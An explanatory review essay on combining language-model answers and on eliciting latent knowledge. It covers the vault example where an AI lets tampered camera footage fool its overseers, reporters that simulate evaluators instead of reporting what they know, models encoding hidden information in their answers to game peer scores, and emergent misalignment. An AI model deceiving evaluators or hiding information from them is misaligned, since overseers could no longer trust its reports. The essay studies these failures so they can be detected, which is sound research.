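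Their most accurate method estimates how often each model is right and weights its vote accordingly. With two possible answers, a model that is right 90% of the time gets about five times the weight of one that is right 60% of the time. The simplest case shows how to estimate accuracy without knowing any answers. Suppose three models err independently, and the first agrees with the second on 74% of questions and with the third on 66%, while the second and third agree on 62%. If the models do better than guessing, they must be right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, respectively.

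Shared errors can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose instead that the second and third models are both right 70% of the time and always give the same answer. The first model is still right 90% of the time and agrees with each of them on 66% of questions. The same calculation then gives an accuracy of 100% for the identical pair and 66% for the best model.

The methods still improved on majority voting with real models. The next table shows the accuracy of four models from different families, including GPT-4o, on three data sets.

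| Data | Majority vote | Inverse SP | Weighted vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences between chatbot answers | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Dropout from a maternal health programme | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

Ai and colleagues also selected 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the models chose the same wrong answer. The weighted vote was right on 25% of these, compared with 17% for the majority vote. Using the correlations therefore helped, but the weighted vote still got three quarters of the questions wrong.

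### When agreement is evidence

Two papers from July 2026 appear to disagree about whether agreement between models is a sign of correctness. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) supports the idea that it is. Liu had four models from different developers solve each problem once, then used their most common answer to choose among 12 solutions from one of the four. On 30 competition mathematics problems, this choice was right 57% of the time, compared with 37% for a majority vote among the 12 solutions. On the science questions in GPQA, the figures were 36% and 33%, a gap that chance could explain.

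Liu measured an error correlation of 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models from one family, and 0.47 between families. If four respondents were each wrong 40% of the time and their errors were independent, all four would be wrong on 2.6% of questions. By Liu's formula, a correlation of 0.68 raises this to 26%, and a correlation of 0.47 raises it to 18%. Models from different developers therefore share fewer errors than repeated samples from one model, but their errors are still far from independent.

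The outcome depends on whether the panel's wrong answers match. In mathematics they usually differ, and a unanimous panel was right 99.5% of the time on a set of 500 problems, compared with 77% on GPQA. Some of the unanimous errors came from a shared habit, such as giving a quantity in the unit that textbooks use by default.

On the other side, Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, 50 for each question. The largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the GPQA entries, and 48% of those confident answers were wrong. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because most of Ding's evidence concerns a model agreeing with itself, which Liu also finds unreliable. In a smaller check, Ding found that GPT and Claude models sometimes share confident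 errors, which fits Liu's results on science questions.

Combining different models can't supply knowledge that none of them has. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected forecasts from 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 94 events that took place after their training data ended. The average forecast favoured the right outcome 51% of the time. Its mean squared error was 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Weights learned from 160 earlier questions with known outcomes cut the error to 0.241, slightly better than always saying 50%, with nine models receiving negative weights. Douven credits the improvement to combining models that make different mistakes, but learning the weights requires ground truth.

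The SP method should be most useful between these extremes, on questions where some models know the answer and others make a tempting mistake. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used predictions for each question, but four of their five models came from two families. Ai and colleagues used models from four families, but their predictions couldn't vary with the question. Neither test shows how well the method would work with more varied models and good predictions for each question.

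### A test to run before trusting the method

A developer should start with questions that resemble the intended use and have known answers, preferably ones that appeared after the models' training data ended. The developer shouldn't choose questions for being ones that models fail, because this can make a reversed rule look good, as it did with Humanity's Last Exam. The prediction prompt should name the group whose answers count. Asking about "language models" in general, or about people, can lead the models to predict the answers of a different group.

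It is better to use the queries on different models than on repeated samples from one model. With an error correlation of 0.68, the error rate among 25 samples is about as noisy as it would be among 1.4 independent respondents. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares two models by taking the questions that at least one of them gets wrong and calculating how often both give the same wrong answer. If at least one model is wrong on 80 questions and they share a wrong answer on 40, the score is 50%. The developer should compare the score with a baseline that allows for each model's error rate and for how often other models' wrong answers coincide. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* proposes choosing the set of models whose answers together carry the most information about the right answer.

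The developer should then look for an informed minority by checking, on questions where the majority is wrong, whether any model gives the right answer and whether the models overestimate support for the wrong answer. If the predictions merely follow each model's own vote, the SP method will add nothing. The developer should also check how often the method rejects a correct majority.

The SP method and majority voting usually agree, so accuracy over the whole set is a poor way to compare them. When a question has two possible answers and the methods differ, exactly one method is right, so the comparison should use only the questions on which they differ. If the SP method is right on 70% of those, the developer needs about 50 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting its advantage. If the methods differ on one question in ten, the developer needs about 500 questions in total, far more than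 the 35 or 100 in each of the tests by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues.

The SP method should also beat the best single model and a weighted vote. The developer should choose the model and the weights on one part of the questions, then compare both with the SP method on the rest. The same split prevents the developer from trying both the SP method and its reverse and keeping whichever happened to win. Replacing a model can change both the votes and the accuracy of the predictions, so the developer should repeat the test each time.

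## Telling what a model knows from what it predicts people believe

Language models learn from text that people wrote, including its mistakes. In 2021, TruthfulQA warned that models would therefore learn to imitate common falsehoods. The problem becomes harder when a model knows more than the people who train it. If those people reward the answers they believe, the model can do well by predicting their beliefs instead of reporting what it has worked out.

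*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. The AI system running the vault predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan and chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans would tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake, so the video would look fine even though the diamond was gone. To predict that video, the system probably has to represent the tampering somehow. Its developers would like to ask whether the diamond is still there and get an answer based on that knowledge. The problem of training a model to report what it knows is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

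### Two reporters with the same training score

The developers could train an extra part of the system, called the reporter, to answer questions about the vault. People can't reliably answer questions about clever tampering, so the developers would train the reporter only on vaults run by a weak AI, whose tricks are obvious on camera. They would hope that the reporter also answers honestly about harder cases.

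Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator puts the system's own picture of the situation into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. The table compares them on 100 imaginary vaults.

| What happened | Number of vaults | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | 60 | "Safe" | "Safe" |
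| A thief took it in full view | 20 | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| A thief took it and faked the video | 20 | "Stolen" | "Safe" |

A weak AI can't produce a convincing fake video, so the training data contain no such cases. The two reporters give the same answers on everything else, so they get the same training score. If people sometimes mislabel a vault, the human simulator scores higher because it copies their mistakes.

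Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version of this. They use the term "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator need not be a person. Suppose the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation. A training method that has no preference among systems that do equally well in training may then produce an evaluation simulator. The theorem shows that such a method can't guarantee avoiding one, but not how likely one is. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and Christiano and colleagues say only that it isn't obvious which reporter they would find.

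### Asking for both answers

In both the Bayesian truth serum and the surprisingly popular method, respondents say what they think is true and predict what others will say, and the method uses the gap between the answers. A direct translator answers the first question, while a human simulator answers both with its prediction of what people will say. Qiu and colleagues suggest in their slides that peer prediction could help with eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), because the better informed can simulate the less informed, as in the rolling-circle puzzle.

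A developer can try this on a single model by asking, in separate prompts, how likely a claim is to be true and what percentage of people would call it true. Here are some made-up answers.

| Claim | Model's probability that it is true | Share of people it expects to say "true" |
|---|---|---|
| The heart pumps blood | 99% | 98% |
| People use only 10% of their brains | 3% | 55% |
| A technical claim that few people have heard of | 90% | 50% |

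A direct translator and a human simulator would give the same answers about the heart, so those answers don't help distinguish the two. The 52-point gap on the brain claim shows that the model isn't just repeating what it expects most people to say, but it doesn't show that the model is right. A developer has to check that separately, which is easy here because science doesn't support the 10% figure.

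The method fails if the model confuses what is true with what people believe. Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025) describes a user who tells ChatGPT he believes people use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. The model replies that the figure is a myth instead of stating his belief. The example comes from an interview with James Zou about a study by Suzgun, Zou and colleagues (2025), who put 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and fact to 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since May 2024 were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. For other people's beliefs ("Mary believes that..."), their accuracy fell by only 1.6%.

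The second figure suggests that these models could track a false belief, and that they failed with users mostly because they tended to correct them. A developer should therefore ask the model about other people's beliefs rather than the user's. Those models are more than a year old, so the developer should also test whether the current model answers such questions correctly.

Another option is to look for both quantities in the model's internal activity. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes while it processes a statement. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes training a probe on statements with known labels and then using it to classify new ones. Here, the developer would train one probe to detect true claims and another to detect claims that most people believe. The training claims have to include popular falsehoods and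 unpopular truths. Otherwise both probes get the same labels, and the developer can't tell which quantity either one detects.

### When the model simulates an expert

Many articles debunk the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, so a model could reject it by simulating a well-read person. That model would also predict that many people believe the myth, so its answer and its prediction would differ as much as those of a direct translator, which reports what it knows. A gap between the two therefore only rules out a model that simulates the typical person.

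The faked video is a worse case. If no security expert could spot the trick, a model that simulates experts will answer that the diamond is safe and predict that everyone else will say so too. Its answer matches its prediction, so a developer who investigates only mismatches would miss the theft.

Christiano and colleagues run into the same difficulty when they try to improve the training data. They imagine a trusted person who runs the vault, tries to fool other people watching, and then labels what really happened. A reporter that simulates the watchers would get these labels wrong. But a reporter could instead simulate someone who checks for every trick a person might think of. That reporter would match all the labels and still miss an attack that depends on physics nobody understands.

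One reply is to compare the model's answer with its predictions of what better and better judges would say. The developer could ask what most adults would say, then neurologists, then neurologists after another year of experiments. An answer that differs from all these predictions is better evidence that the model is reporting its own view.

Trainers can use the same idea by collecting labels from increasingly careful evaluators and hoping that the model extrapolates to the truth. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's review of proposals from a contest it held after publishing the vault example, gives a counterexample. The model may learn to simulate an evaluator who is somewhat better than any in the data but whom a thief can still fool. Tagging each label with the evaluator's quality makes it harder for the model to use a single simulator for all of them. But the training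 data contains no labels from a perfect evaluator, so nobody knows how the model will respond to a request for one. The same objection applies to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes a range of oversight quality during training and an "ideal" evaluator afterwards. However, the centre looks for any case in which a method could fail, and such a case may be rare in practice.

A different reply relies on questions that people know they can't answer. On these, a human simulator should be unsure, while a model that knows the answer should be confident. The developer can choose such questions for testing, even though people who watch a faked video are confidently wrong rather than unsure. If a probe finds a quantity inside the model that gives correct answers with high confidence on the test questions, the developer can then read the same quantity when the video looks fine.

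This is the most promising way to separate the two reporters, but it has two weaknesses. First, a simulated expert, too, may be confident where ordinary people are unsure. Second, confidence may not mean knowledge. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) mixed solutions to maths problems with political value judgements. They wanted methods to give the value judgements scores in the middle, since these have no factual answer. But all the methods that used no correct labels for the task scored the political judgements about as confidently as the maths solutions. A developer should therefore include some questions without factual answers, to see whether the model or the probe is confident about those too.

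### One model is not a crowd

The proof behind the SP method assumes a crowd with independent signals. If a model always gives the same answer, that answer gets 100% of the votes, so the method picks it as long as the model predicts that fewer than 100% of people would give it.

Sampling the model many times doesn't create a crowd, because the samples share the same knowledge and mistakes. If 80% of the samples answer "false" and the model predicts its own behaviour correctly, the actual and predicted shares match, and no answer is surprisingly popular. With one model, a gap between belief and prediction is a reason to investigate, but no theorem establishes which of the two is right.

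A group of different models comes closer to what the theorem requires. Suppose that nine models out of ten are human simulators and one is a direct translator, and that all ten base their predictions on this mix. Of the 80 vaults that look safe, 20 hide a theft. When a vault looks safe, the simulators vote "safe" but assign a one-in-four chance to the translator voting "stolen", so they predict 2.5% of the vote for "stolen". If there has been a theft, the translator votes "stolen" and predicts 10%, so the average prediction is 3.25%. The actual share is 10%, which is higher than predicted, so the SP method correctly picks "stolen" on the strength of one informed vote. If the diamond is safe, "stolen" gets no votes against an average prediction of 2.25%, and the method correctly picks "safe".

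The example depends on good predictions and a reliable dissenter. In the tests described earlier, models predicted consensus better than they recognised truth, but that ability isn't enough here because the simulators have to allow for a model with information they lack. If the tenth model raised false alarms, the SP method would still adopt its answer. The developer would need some vaults with known contents to tell whether the dissenter was reliable or faulty.

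### When the other models simulate people

The lone translator does much worse when payment is based on agreement. One example is Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which pays for agreement beyond chance, applied to all 100 vaults.

| Pair | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human simulators | 100% | 68% | 0.32 |
| A simulator and a translator | 80% | 56% | 0.24 |
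| Two direct translators | 100% | 52% | 0.48 |

A translator among simulators scores 0.24 and could score 0.32 by simulating people too. The simulation is then the signal that the models share, like the colour of the restaurant's sign. The rule rewards them for reporting it faithfully, so they all count as honest under the rule.

Translators do better among themselves, because their reports carry more information. With these numbers, translation scores higher than simulation once more than a quarter of a model's peers are translators. This gives some support to Qiu and colleagues' recommendation of large, varied groups. But their theorem doesn't show that a varied group will contain translators, and models from different developers may all have learned from human text and human ratings. The translators in this example also know exactly the same things. If each could detect different tricks,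 they would agree less often and the threshold would be higher.

The Alignment Research Center makes a similar objection to training several reporters and keeping those that agree. Agreement helps only if some of them are already direct translators, and producing even one would solve most of the problem. If training favours human simulators, selecting for agreement will favour them further. The objection is weaker against the SP method, which can choose the answer of a single reporter that disagrees with the rest, but it still needs at least one direct translator.

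Some contestants proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers help another AI, for example to predict what the cameras will show later. This resembles the scores proposed by Qiu and colleagues, and in both cases a model can hide useful information in its choice of words. Restricting the model to "yes" or "no" removes most of that freedom. But it can still use its answers as a code on questions where people are unsure, since nobody can tell that those answers are arbitrary. A developer who scores models on unsettled questions should therefore check that their answers are consistent with one another and with the known answers to other questions.

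Even if the score favours translation during training, the problem still differs from the one economists solve with payments, as Friedl and colleagues point out. An auction can give bidders a reason to be truthful when they bid, because the winner receives the object afterwards. In ELK, the model has to keep answering honestly after training, when nobody scores it. Peer scores can train a model on questions that people can't check, which the vault's developers couldn't do, but the training still won't cover every situation.

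### Whether models represent truth and belief separately

Comparing internal quantities works only if a model represents what is true separately from what somebody believes. There is fairly good evidence that models represent other people's beliefs. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that changing models' internal activity changed their answers about what a character believes. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and sees a colleague swap it for almond milk. The model first answered that Noor thought it was oat milk. After the change, it answered correctly. In another story, the change turned a right answer into a wrong one. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that probes could decode a protagonist's beliefs from many parts of models that process images or video as well as text.

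Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether such beliefs replace a model's own. They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. A model playing Darwin, for example, should accept that light travels through a substance called the aether. They used a truth probe to score false claims that the characters would have believed, on a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

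Training the model to answer in character raised these scores by only 0.05. When the model asserted one of the claims and was told that many experts disagreed, it maintained the claim only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims that the character would have accepted. Sturgeon and colleagues also looked for the direction in the model's activity that separates falsehoods a character would believe from falsehoods he would reject. It was almost exactly at right angles to the direction for truth (a cosine of −0.003, where 1 would mean the same direction). This is the best evidence here that a model can distinguish what is true from what a particular person believes.

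The characters' false beliefs averaged 0.43 after training, which implies a score of about 0.38 beforehand, far above the 0 for ordinary falsehoods. This makes the result less clear-cut, because claims that educated people once believed are plausible, and the probe may partly measure plausibility. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. That is a serious weakness for telling a direct translator from a human simulator, because a faked video is also plausible.

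Other work also suggests caution about truth probes. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that results depend heavily on which layer of the model a probe reads, since early layers seem to capture superficial features. Asking the model to judge correctness also changes the direction the probe finds, and sometimes makes the probe work better on new tasks. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that most probes classify every statement as true or false, even when it concerns something the model has never encountered. A probe may then reflect its makers' labels more than the model's representation.

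Methods that use no labels avoid copying the labellers' beliefs. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization and tested it on a comparison task that models do much better than people. The method reached 80% accuracy, as high as training on correct labels, while human annotators reached about 60%. The model therefore wasn't just simulating those annotators. But without labels, the method can't be directed to a particular concept. It failed when the "better" poem was defined as the one that mentioned the sun, because the model didn't already associate the sun with quality.

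For the same reason, a label-free method can find somebody's opinion instead of the truth. Canavan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B maths problems with one right and one wrong solution, and added that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, whereas extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but the labels from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy.

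Combining several probes, or adding labels from an easier task, helped only sometimes. The failures are also hard to notice in practice, because a developer without labels can't see that accuracy has fallen. These experiments used small models and deliberately awkward data, but a developer can run the same kind of test by adding a stranger's opinion to questions with known answers and checking whether the supposed truth signal changes.

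### Honest reports of false beliefs

Even a perfect direct translator reports only what the model believes. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the model thinks most likely and a truthful answer as the correct one. A football referee who wrongly suspects his assistants of taking bribes, and so overrules a correct call, is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable settings, the honest answer is also the truthful one if the system is sufficiently capable and its observations are enough to determine the answer. A less capable system, or one that lacks the necessary evidence, can give an honest answer that is wrong.

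Developers can also give a model false beliefs. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that standard truth probes tended to classify false facts as true after they were implanted through prompts or further training. This seems to conflict with the role-play results, where prompts hardly changed what the model represented as true. But a model could reasonably treat a claim presented as fact differently from a request to play someone who believes it.

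Sturgeon and colleagues found that the type of training also matters. They trained the model to answer in character, and also tried a more thorough method that teaches it the character's outlook as well. They compared both with emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general.

| Training | Rise in truth score of false claims | Stands by them when challenged | Reasons from them consistently |
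|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Thorough character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the claims differed between the experiments. The misaligned model's rise in the table is for claims that denied historical atrocities or praised those responsible. The model given thorough character training defended its false claims about as often as the misaligned one, but its truth scores rose less than half as much, so behaviour alone is a poor guide.

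If training has changed what a model believes, the Bayesian truth serum, the surprisingly popular method and a good probe can all report the new belief accurately, even if it is false. The best defence is to compare models with different training data, because an error implanted in one may not appear in the others. This comparison can't reveal errors that all the models learned from the same human sources. To find those, the developer needs an experiment, measurement or record that doesn't depend on what people or models already believe.
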